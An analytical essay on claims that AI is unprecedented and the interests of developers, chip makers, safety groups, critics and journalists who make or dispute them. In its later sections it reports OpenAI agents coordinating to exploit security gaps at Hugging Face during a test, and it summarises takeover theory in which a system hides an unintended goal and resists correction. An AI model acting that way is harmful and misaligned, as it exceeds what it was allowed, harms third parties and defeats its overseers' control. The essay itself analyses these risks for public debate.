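# Claims that AI is unprecedented, and the interests of those who make them

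## Who says AI is unprecedented, and what they stand to gain

Many of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) describe it as unlike any earlier technology, and many of the people who warn about AI describe its dangers in the same way. Both groups gain from being believed, because it helps the companies sell shares and products and helps the campaigners attract donations and an audience. Critics argue that these interests account for much of what the public hears about AI, and that listeners should discount it for that reason. Defenders reply that who profits from a claim doesn't determine whether it is true, and that outsiders can check much of the evidence.

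Two companies are central to the dispute. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, develops the Claude models. OpenAI develops ChatGPT and is Anthropic's closest competitor. Three other organisations do much of the outside checking. METR, a nonprofit research group in California, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks trends in AI and runs its own tests, including a set of very hard mathematics problems.

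### Novelty claims

A *novelty claim* is a claim that AI, its pace or its dangers have no real precedent, so past experience is a poor guide. Anthropic made one on October 26, 2026, in the prospectus it filed before its share sale: "For the first time in history, intelligence is something humans can build." The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic* disputes this, arguing that language models reproduce the outputs of human intelligence but do not possess intelligence itself. Anthropic also predicted that AI would transform every sector of the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet" (quoted in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

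Nate Soares argues that AI poses a new kind of danger. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. In an interview published by Exame on September 22, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), he argued that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. Once they are strong enough to succeed, he argued, there will be no second chance to learn from the mistake as science usually does (this is the reporter's paraphrase). MIRI has long held this position. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Problem* that developing smarter-than-human AI this decade would end in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

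Anyone who accepts that AI is unprecedented gives up a normal way of judging a new technology, which is to look at what similar ones did. The claim goes back at least to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that machines of superhuman intelligence would bring about a "singularity". *Is This the Singularity?* explains that he meant a point past which people would have to discard their old models of the world.

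Malik Ahmed Khan, an equity analyst at Morningstar, told NPR that Anthropic's long-term success may depend on how fast businesses adopt AI, and he cited two precedents. Radios went from about 10% to 90% penetration in the United States within a decade, while washing machines took several decades. If AI resembles either, investors can at least debate which one. But if AI outdoes electricity and the internet, as Anthropic claims, neither precedent helps them much, and a price that looks absurd by historical standards may be fair. Soares's claim similarly makes precedent less useful to regulators. Governments have often let a technology spread, watched for accidents and then written rules, but that approach works only if people survive the first serious accident.

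However, few people who call AI unprecedented reject every comparison with the past. In the same prospectus, Anthropic expected economic disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported. That is a difference of degree, so earlier technologies still provide a lower bound. Soares thinks the danger has no parallel, yet he takes his remedy from nuclear arms control. He wants the United States and China to treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring.

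### Stakes and who holds them

An *interested party* is someone who gains money, influence, standing or work if others believe a claim, whether or not it is true. The party's *stake* is what it stands to gain or lose from that belief. An interested party can profit long before anyone learns whether the claim is true. Anthropic's seven founders sold 23.6 million of their own shares in November 2026 at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. The sale came to nearly $2 billion, years before anyone will be able to say whether AI has outdone electricity.

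Developers have the widest range of stakes. Their shares rise when people believe in the technology, and they have to keep raising money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Developers also have a stake in regulation. WGCU reported that technology shares sank after the US midterm elections as investors anticipated that the incoming Congress would crack down on the industry.

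Chip makers profit from AI developers' spending. Demand for AI computing drove a sevenfold rise in Nvidia's shares through early October 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, which puts Huang's stake in the company at 3.61%. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) gives Nvidia's market value as around $4 trillion, so his stake is worth about $144 billion. Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning, according to Business Today's *Jensen Huang reveals why he resigned from Nvidia*. He gains when people believe that AI is powerful but not dangerous, and he has said that he sees "zero chance" of AI ending humanity. He has also gained from favourable rules. Observer credits his lobbying with helping to reverse a US ban on chip sales to China in 2025. Customers with headquarters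 in China supplied $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue, roughly 8%, in the three months to July 26, 2026.

Safety groups depend on donations and compete for attention. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book of that name, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, was an instant bestseller and that a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress. They marked its first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies, which is more consistent with an interest in attention than in royalties.

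Academics mostly have their careers and status at stake. Professors known for predicting catastrophe, or for calling the danger hype, lose standing if events prove them wrong. Critics outside the universities face the same risk, since their audiences come to them to hear claims of novelty denied. Journalists gain readers from dramatic stories, and some of their employers take money from the companies they cover. NPR's report on Anthropic's share sale, carried by WGCU, ends with a notice that Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR.

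These groups overlap. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and leads a safety nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In the lectures behind *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he warned that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and could succeed. He spoke for himself, not for the foundation. If the public believes him, his nonprofit may find it easier to raise money, but OpenAI may face stricter rules, so it is hard to say whether the warning serves his interests on balance.

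### The size of the developers' stakes

Anthropic's share sale was the largest in history. It raised about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received about $91.6 billion and the selling shareholders the rest, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026) gives the same totals from the company's statement. These final figures came on November 20, 2026, after the banks that ran the sale had taken up an option on 147 million extra shares, so earlier reports give $81.3 billion. A private sale at the same share price brought in another $26 billion, for a total of about $119.5 billion before fees. The seven buyers in the private sale were all technology companies, and most of them make or design chips. Nvidia was due to take $10 billion.

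The founders sold only about 1.4% of their shares, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on what investors believe later and, in the end, on what the company earns. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* lists roughly 231 million to 244 million shares for each of them. Together they hold about 1.68 billion shares, worth some $140 billion at the sale price. The Paypers (2026) gives a rounder figure of $150 billion, for about 10% of the company.

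All seven have pledged to give 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes. On the lower estimate, each would keep about $4 billion and give away about $16 billion. The pledge greatly reduces their private gain but weakens the incentive less, since a founder with causes to fund still wants a high share price. The founders will also keep control through a special share that carries 50.1% of shareholder votes.

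Other companies own far more of Anthropic than its founders do. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts the stakes after the sale at around 14.7% for Amazon and around 13.7% for Google's parent, Alphabet.

OpenAI has not yet listed, so private funding rounds set its valuation. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the first $11 billion of the latest round on November 6. Within a week the total had reached $15 billion at the same valuation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. OpenAI had sought as much as $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, so investors did not simply accept the valuation it asked for. Even so, $1.25 trillion is about 47% above the $852 billion valuation of its March round.

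These totals overstate how much money depends on any single claim that AI is unprecedented. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and customers who find Claude useful would presumably keep paying for it if AI proved no more novel than the internet. A share price combines the value of present sales with the value of a transformed economy. The speculative part does seem to be large, though, and it changes quickly. The Paypers reported that prospective buyers put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October, between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on November 5. Although some of that movement followed the wider market, the estimates fell by $700 billion or more in about five weeks.

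### Claims against interest

Interested parties sometimes appear to make a *claim against interest*, a statement that harms its maker if others believe it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development of the technology the company sells. At face value this is a clear case, because investors who took the suggestion seriously would expect slower growth.

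Anthropic, however, made the slowdown conditional on its global peers agreeing and on a means of enforcement, so its rivals would share the losses. Critics call such warnings "doom marketing", and if they are right that the warnings make the product look more impressive, Anthropic may lose nothing.

A statement can also harm one of the speaker's interests and serve another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". If investors believed him, Anthropic's equity, including his own, would lose value. But his post went viral, which brought him attention. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has since pledged to donate the equity.

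### Four ways a stake can enter a claim

Lying is the most familiar way, and the only one that requires bad faith. A liar states what he or she believes to be false. In December 2026 some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about Nvidia's chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied it, saying "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, 2026). This is only an accusation, and it concerns sales rather than the novelty of AI, but it shows what accusers would have to prove, which is that the statements were false and that Huang knew it. Either point would be very hard to prove about novelty claims, because they are mostly about the future.

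Sincere people often exaggerate. The research firm IDC estimates that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031. For comparison, world output last year was $118 trillion. Anthropic cited the estimate in its prospectus as probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic may turn out to be right, so nobody can yet say whether it exaggerated. The managers of a company whose revenue grew by 1,300% in a year could sincerely think any outside forecast too low. But a series of such judgements should worry a reader if they all favour the company's financial interests, even if each is defensible alone.

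In selective disclosure, every statement is true, but the speaker shows only the results that favour one side. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. This need not be concealment, since a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares, and lawyers who follow the form will fill it with risks to shareholders. Chakravorti proposes a second kind of prospectus for AI, a remedy that treats the gap as a fault in the form. Mowshowitz, less charitably, thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he is right, Anthropic's financial stake led it to understate its claim that AI is unprecedented, at least about the dangers.

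The people who know AI systems from the inside are likely to have thought AI momentous before they joined the field. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely. Their company now presents its mission as a competitive advantage that helps it attract talented staff, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. A programmer who thinks of AI as ordinary software has less reason to apply there, and hardly any reason to apply to MIRI. Even if every employee answered honestly, a survey of the whole staff could still mislead, much as a survey of churchgoers would mislead about how many people believe in God. Proof that a particular researcher is sincere therefore answers the charge of lying, but not the other three charges.

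## The criti-hype critique and the claim that warnings advertise the product

People with nothing to sell can also spread exaggerated claims about a technology by attacking it. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, made this argument in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, and called the habit *criti-hype*. Writers have since used the word against AI companies that warn about their own products, which is a different accusation and harder to prove.

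### Vinsel's complaint about critics

Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes Vinsel's essay at length. Vinsel began with promoters, such as Elon Musk and the press officers of start-ups, who announce that some technology will soon transform society. He then described critics who accept the promised transformation but replace its benefits with dangers, as if they had covered the press releases "with hellscapes". He defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". These critics get their material from hype, and they add to it because an alarmed audience comes away more convinced that the technology works.

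Vinsel aimed much of this criticism at universities. Since at least the 1990s, he wrote, researchers have won grants to study the social and moral effects of one "emerging" technology after another, and many, though not all, have repeated or amplified the promoters' most dramatic predictions. Researchers have an incentive to do this, because a sociologist who concludes that a much-promoted technology will change very little has a weak case for a second grant to study its effects.

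Critics can also make a promoter's claims more believable than the promoter can. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology writer, argued in Pluralistic's *I assure you, an AI didn't write a terrible "George Carlin" routine* (2024) that a manager may discount a vendor's claim that software can replace the staff, but may believe it if the vendor's opponents are panicking about mass unemployment. Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* made a similar complaint about Barack Obama, who had blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories. Companies that sell advertising want advertisers to believe their software can change people's minds, so anyone who accuses them of brainwashing the public is repeating their sales pitch.

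The historian David Brock drew a related distinction in 2019 between "wishful worries" and "actual agonies". A wishful worry is about a problem that would exist only if a technology delivered what its promoters promise. SuperHi, an online school, lists his three examples: what basic income to pay when robots and AI do all the work, how to fight boredom when biotechnology has greatly lengthened human life, and what dilemmas people will face when neurotechnology has made them near superheroes. Discussing such problems takes time from harms that people suffer today.

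In 2024 Vinsel proposed that scholars begin with suffering, such as unsafe housing, dirty water or insecure work, and only then ask what technology has to do with it. The education researcher Neil Selwyn describes this remedy in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. He admits that he had felt tempted to join the attacks on emotion-detecting classroom software without checking how many schools used it, when hardly any did.

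Vinsel's advice to start from present pain is sensible for research on existing harms, but it would exclude any danger that has not yet hurt anyone. If Soares is right that superhuman AI would leave no survivors to learn from the mistake, scholars who follow this advice will never come across the problem. They can use Vinsel's method to judge that other subjects deserve their time more, but not to determine whether a danger without precedent is real.

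### The senator and the emotion detectors

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, shows how criti-hype can affect regulation. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft have offered software that they claim can tell what a person feels from their face. The software relies on Basic Emotion Theory, which holds that a given emotion produces the same expression in everyone. But psychologists have repeatedly found that expressions vary between cultures and are unreliable even within one, since a person may scowl from anger or concentration. Sharma therefore classes emotion recognition as "Impossible AI", software that no amount of engineering could make work.

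Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon had a different objection. He feared that governments would use the software to identify dissidents in public places with great accuracy, and so he conceded the vendors' main claim, that it works. A legislator who shared his fear might ban police from using emotion recognition at protests but still let employers score job applicants with it and detectives try it on suspects. Those employers and detectives would also have heard a senator with no wish to help the vendors say that the product works.

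His objection would also make one legal remedy harder to use. Sharma suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could treat software that can't do what its makers claim as a deceptive product. Officials would find it hard to accuse a company of deceiving its customers while warning the public that its product works too well.

European campaigners attacked the science instead. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, only required companies to notify people and protect their data when using emotion recognition. A large coalition of civil society groups called the technology pseudoscience, and critics of the draft argued that mild rules risked making it look legitimate. The final Act banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, though not in criminal investigations. In the United States, Senator Ron Wyden called emotion detection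 "bunk science" in 2023, but no federal ban had followed when Sharma wrote.

Merkley could have voiced the same fear without conceding that the software works, because a government that trusts a bad emotion detector may still arrest people for scowling. The charge of criti-hype holds against him because psychologists had tested the vendors' claim that faces reliably reveal feelings and found it false. If the claim had been true, his warning would have accurately described a danger, and the vendors would have liked it just as much.

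### From outside critics to the companies themselves

In Vinsel's sense of the word, the promoter and the critic are different people, but the meaning soon began to shift. Vice, introducing a podcast with Vinsel as its guest, described criti-hype as a kind of "techno doomerism" and added that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". The freelance writer Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defined it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Richard Seymour quoted Vinsel's original definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but he too applied it to an industry that warns about its own product. Both articles responded to the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

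Anyone who accuses an outside critic of criti-hype can first compare texts to see whether the critic adopted a promoter's claim, and then check whether the technology does what both say. The critic's motives hardly matter, and Merkley, for example, presumably did not want to sell emotion detectors.

When a company warns about its own product, anyone who accuses it of hype has to show that the warning is inflated and that the company benefits from it, but not that the company borrowed the claim from someone else. Those who call the warning a strategy must also show that the company issued it to get that benefit. Internal emails or sworn testimony might reveal that intention, and sales figures, share prices and lobbying records could help establish the benefit. None of this evidence would show that the warning is inflated, which requires testing the technology.

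The more careful accusers don't claim to know the motive. Seymour has no doubt that Coxon believes what he said. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, took the same position in Undark in 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He thought most signatories, some of them his mentors and friends, were sincere, but he still believed that market forces were at work. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) describes the warnings as part of the sell, "intentional or not".

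These critics say the warnings have three effects: they make a product look powerful by presenting it as dangerous, create fear that leads to rules that hurt rivals, and distract the public from present harms with distant risks. Writers often treat the three as one claim, although they lead to different and sometimes opposite predictions.

### Danger as a sign of power

Investors in AI companies need to believe that the technology justifies the price, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds extremely powerful. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, adds that customers can infer that AI capable of destroying the human race can also deal with their emails.

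Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online education company Coursera, made the same argument about investors at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that he called the claim that a company's product could wipe out humanity ridiculous, but "an effective tactic to convince investors that maybe your technology is really powerful". Calo thought the warnings would also make people afraid of being left behind. A business that hears how powerful AI is may hurry to adopt it, and a government may hurry to develop it before China does.

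The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* offers a different psychological explanation. Studies going back to the 1940s found that speakers can be more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people, if they admit the weaknesses of their own case. On this account the warning makes the company look honest, whereas Serazio and Ng think it makes the product look strong. The difference matters for testing the idea, because admitting that a chatbot makes mistakes might win trust but would not make the chatbot seem powerful.

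Most industries do not advertise by warning that their products are dangerous. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) points out that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report on the possibility that its pickup trucks will burst into flames, which would be absurd and would not sell trucks.

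A likely reason is that nobody buys a reactor for its ability to melt down or a truck for its ability to catch fire. With AI, the dangerous ability and the one for sale can be the same. A model that finds hidden flaws in operating systems could help criminals break into them, and a security company would pay for the same ability. If danger does advertise AI, we would expect companies to publicise the dangers that come from their models' abilities and say much less about those that come from failures, such as invented facts or deleted files. We would also expect warnings to cluster around the times when companies need capital, and buyers and investors to think more highly of a company's technology after a warning.

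Loss of control, the danger that Coxon and Soares have in mind, is an awkward thing to advertise. A system that could outwit its makers must be clever, but a customer who wants software to answer emails doesn't want it to ignore instructions. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's prospectus played the danger down, that is also a problem for the critics' argument, because the danger is supposed to impress investors. The conventions of a prospectus may explain the difference in tone, though.

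### GPT-2

The usual precedent is GPT-2, a text-generating program that OpenAI announced in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would withhold the model from general release because it was too dangerous, but eventually released it. According to The Straits Times, nothing happened except that people grew more curious about what OpenAI was building.

The story suggests that a company can attract attention by withholding a product. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's warning was false, let alone a stunt. The release would have passed without disaster if OpenAI had exaggerated, but it probably would have done so too if the company had correctly judged the risk to be small but worth some caution, or if the delay had given others time to prepare. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how likely OpenAI thought misuse was and how hard anyone looked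 for it afterwards. Misuse of a text generator is easy to miss because readers of a fraudulent message seldom learn what wrote it.

The attention also doesn't prove that the warning benefited the company. A company that announced an unusually fluent text generator and released it the same day would have attracted attention too. The benefit depends on how much the warning added, which can't be determined from the story alone.

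GPT-2 does give people a reason to be less impressed when a developer says a model is too dangerous to release and offers nothing else. The Straits Times compares GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to a few approved companies in April 2026. But Anthropic said Mythos had found particular flaws in particular software, and outsiders can look for those flaws.

### Rules that hurt rivals

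*Regulatory capture* occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Ng gave it as the third motive for the warnings, after publicity and investment. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model is seriously threatened if someone else publishes a comparable one online for free. According to Ng, companies are stoking fear to persuade governments to block such models.

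If frightened legislators required every developer to pass an expensive safety test, a company with billions in revenue could absorb the cost, but a university laboratory or a start-up might not be able to. A rule that made developers responsible for what users do would be even harder on developers who release their models freely, because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it.

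If capture explains the warnings, the companies that give them should lobby for rules of this kind and resist rules that would reduce their own sales, and companies whose business depends on free models should warn less. Undark reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the extinction statement and also warned the European Union that his company would leave if regulation became too burdensome. This fits the capture explanation, but an executive who sincerely feared extinction and thought the European rules were bad would do the same.

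Regulatory capture can happen even when the danger is real. Ng himself compares AI to aviation, which engineers made safe by finding and fixing faults over many years. Governments also certify aircraft, and certification is so expensive that few newcomers can afford to build an airliner. Established manufacturers benefit from that barrier, but passengers still need aircraft to be certified. Anyone who opposes an AI safety rule because it would help Anthropic has to show that the rule does little for safety, or that a cheaper rule would do as much.

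Ng has a stake too. He founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build things with AI, and free models probably bring him more students. If Anthropic's interest in regulation is a reason to discount its warnings, the same reasoning applies to Ng's reassurance.

### Distraction from present harms

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, contrasts the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to scientific findings about smoking by asking for more research rather than attacking the findings directly. Other industries copied them, and in 2026 Meta and YouTube were still using the argument in court against the charge that they had designed addictive products. AI executives, according to Kayser-Bril, instead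 draw attention to enormous harms that their products might do in future.

His main example is the EU's AI Act. In March 2023, while legislators were negotiating it and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models. Kayser-Bril notes that none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had devised in the United States. He writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He adds that Musk had similarly promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, in 2013 to derail a planned high-speed railway in California.

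Calo explains why companies might prefer to talk about extinction. Correcting the errors and biases of existing systems, or reducing their energy use, takes staff and money. He expected that companies could satisfy a demand to reduce the risk of extinction with vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Money and attention spent on a speculative danger are not available for a present one. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, similarly warns in Prospect that governments which build regulation around a future fantasy will "give up on the hard work of governing the technology in front of us".

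If the critics are right, news coverage and legislation on present harms should decline as talk of extinction grows. Companies would also emphasise distant dangers most when a law about present ones is close to passing, and would propose remedies that cost them little.

The AI Act is a less convincing example than Kayser-Bril suggests. European politicians had other reasons to go easy on the industry, such as the fear of falling behind the United States. The 2021 draft, as Sharma records, did not ban emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but the final Act does, so legislators strengthened at least one rule about a present harm while they were supposedly distracted. The record is mixed, though, because they also left wide exemptions for the police.

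The companies' recent warnings don't fit the theory well either, because some draw attention to job losses, which the warnings are supposedly meant to distract people from. The Straits Times observes that executives have largely moved on from extinction to unemployment and cyberattacks. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

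A company that wants capture should ask for strict laws soon, while one that wants distraction should try to delay them. A critic who cites capture when a company supports a bill and distraction when it opposes one can explain anything the company does. Both accounts could be true of a company that sought heavy rules for free models and light rules on bias and copyright, but the critic would have to make that claim before looking at the lobbying records.

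### What the critics assume about the technology

People who call a warning hype are assuming that it overstates what AI can do, which is the point in dispute. A warning can be true and also impress investors. The company benefits whether or not the warning is true, so the benefit isn't evidence either way. Makers of flood barriers gain when people fear floods, but no one would use their profits to predict how high a river will rise. The company's interest in being believed is a reason not to take its word, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

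Seymour sees that he needs an argument about the technology itself and gives one in Jacobin. According to the theory of AI takeover, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system might acquire a goal its designers did not intend, hide it, and resist anyone who tried to change it. Seymour answers that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, because it is a fixed mathematical function that runs when someone uses it. In his view, researchers speak of its "goals" because the word helps them predict its output, and those who fear a takeover mistake this figure of speech for a cause that could produce further goals, such as survival.

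This is the right kind of argument, because it would refute the warnings if it succeeded. But a system can work towards a result without wanting anything, as a thermostat does when it heats a room. Safety depends on whether an AI system, once connected to tools, keeps working towards a result that its operators would forbid. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, coordinated to exploit security gaps at Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. They were pursuing a goal in a test, according to Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*. Hugging Face suffered the attack whether or not those agents had goals in Seymour's sense.

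An attack on one website is a long way from human extinction. Ng doesn't deny that the attack happened, but he regards it as a set of engineering problems and credits OpenAI with taking them more seriously since. Coxon's side expects the systems to become dangerous faster than engineers can fix them. This is a disagreement about AI itself, and showing who profits can't settle it.

Jones disagrees with the people he attacks less than his title suggests. He thinks rogue AI could pose serious risks by building bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure, and he objects mainly to talk of apocalypse. To show that technology leaders exaggerate, he recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to end spam within two years and that Musk promised a man on Mars within ten. These promises of benefits are a reason to distrust executives who predict "universal extreme wealth", as Altman has, but they give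 little reason to distrust researchers who predict harm.

Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might cause catastrophe, they should stop making them at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wrote this in June 2026, after Anthropic published a report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. The companies usually answer that less careful developers would carry on without them. That belief can be sincere, but it also suits an AI company's interests very well.

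The dilemma is about how the companies behave. Even if Newport is right and Anthropic is acting immorally by building something it believes to be dangerous, that doesn't make the danger any smaller. One of his readers compared AI companies with the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew of grave risks and kept selling. Unlike Anthropic, those companies hid what they knew, but they show that a company can believe its product is dangerous and still sell it.

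Big Technology rejects the marketing theory, arguing that the warnings encourage politicians to call for pauses just when the companies must grow quickly to justify their valuations. If the warnings are marketing, it says, they are a massive failure. It also distinguishes the companies from employees who speak out, who can gain podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a campaign group while their employer loses. But the warnings could have been intended as marketing even if they failed. Anthropic's record share sale two months later shows that the warnings had not driven investors away, though investors may have bought shares for other reasons.

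Some of AI's fiercest opponents also want critics to stop saying that warnings advertise the product. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, complain that critics spend their effort calling AI snake oil and dismissing talk of doom as advertising. Meanwhile, they write, governments are revoking visas because AI tools flagged something a person said. It makes little difference to that person whether the vendor oversold the software.

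### Reporters who don't ask for evidence

Critics accused of assuming what they need to prove can answer that the people who predict extinction should supply the evidence, and that they themselves don't have to show AI is harmless. They say journalists have failed to press for that evidence. Jones complains that reporters repeat round numbers and seldom ask where they came from. Nielsen (2024), in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*, had already described AI coverage as led by industry sources, with reporters often taking claims about present and future abilities at face value.

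*Prospect* gives the example of a BBC *Newsnight* interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, on September 9, 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god." Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to how the news decides who counts as an expert. She says reporters are too ready to believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, since both groups proclaim the technology's power. In her view, reporters ignore the technology's critics or put them in what she calls the "sceptics box".

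This is a good objection to Hubinger's number. Even Big Technology, which rejects the marketing theory, calls such percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics. A presenter could have asked Hinton what he would expect to see if the true figure were 1%, or what discovery would make him lower his estimate.

The answer, however, makes a milder accusation than the original. The critics Vinsel described repeated inflated claims, while Hubinger's claim is, on this view, only unsupported, and unsupported claims sometimes turn out to be true. A reporter's failure to ask for evidence does not mean that there is none. Anthropic's statements about software flaws can be checked one by one, so a reporter would also be wrong to treat them like Hubinger's percentage.

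Reporters should put the same questions to people who say the danger is small. In 2023 Calo wrote in Undark that the risk was low, because there was "no obvious path" from programs that predict the next word to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. Three years later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They did not defeat every effort to contain them, so Calo may still be right, but his confidence in 2023 needed evidence as much as Hubinger's did in 2026.

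## The charge that safety advocates profit from alarm

The researchers and campaigners who warn about AI from outside the companies usually have no shares to sell, but many earn a living from the subject. Donors pay their salaries, fellowships bring students into the field, and publishers and broadcasters want authors who can describe a great and imminent danger. Someone who decided the danger was small, or a century away, could lose much of this support. Critics conclude that the advocates have as much reason to exaggerate as any start-up does, and a few people in the movement have said so too.

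### Baptists, bootleggers and paid advocates

Andrew Ng makes the charge in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. Several of the incentives he lists apply to people without an AI product. Frightening claims attract publicity, and they let legislators pose as saving the public from extinction. Someone who persuades lawmakers to put new duties on AI developers can also then sell those developers help in complying. Ng accuses a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, of this conflict of interest.

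Ng also describes how a sincere person might come to exaggerate. People he has watched began with mild statements about the dangers of AI, received praise and attention, and became more alarmist over time. Some felt obliged to stay consistent with the public position they had taken. This is plausible, and it would apply equally to a sceptic whose readers praise each firmer denial. But it is Ng's own impression of people he disagrees with, and he admits that the motives behind any one person's actions are hard to guess. He says this is why he usually argues about what a policy would do rather than about its supporters' motives.

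In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) compared the campaign for AI regulation to the one that led the United States to prohibit alcohol in the 1920s. He divided the supporters of such reforms into "Baptists", who sincerely believe society needs new laws to prevent a disaster, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from those laws. Devout Christians wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was ruining the country's morals, and criminals made fortunes selling it once the ban removed their lawful competitors. In AI, Andreessen's Baptists believe the technology threatens humanity, and his bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep start-ups out. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on a podcast his firm sponsors.

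Andreessen extended this theory of regulatory capture from companies to advocates, writing that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger as well. This changes the meaning of the word, because bootleggers profited from Prohibition itself, while paid temperance campaigners earned their money from the campaign and might have needed new jobs once it succeeded. Similarly, a safety researcher on a grant benefits as long as donors stay worried, whether or not a law passes, and may lose the grant if a law solves the problem. Andreessen could answer that new laws create work for inspectors and advisers, as Ng's example suggests, but he would have to show this case by case.

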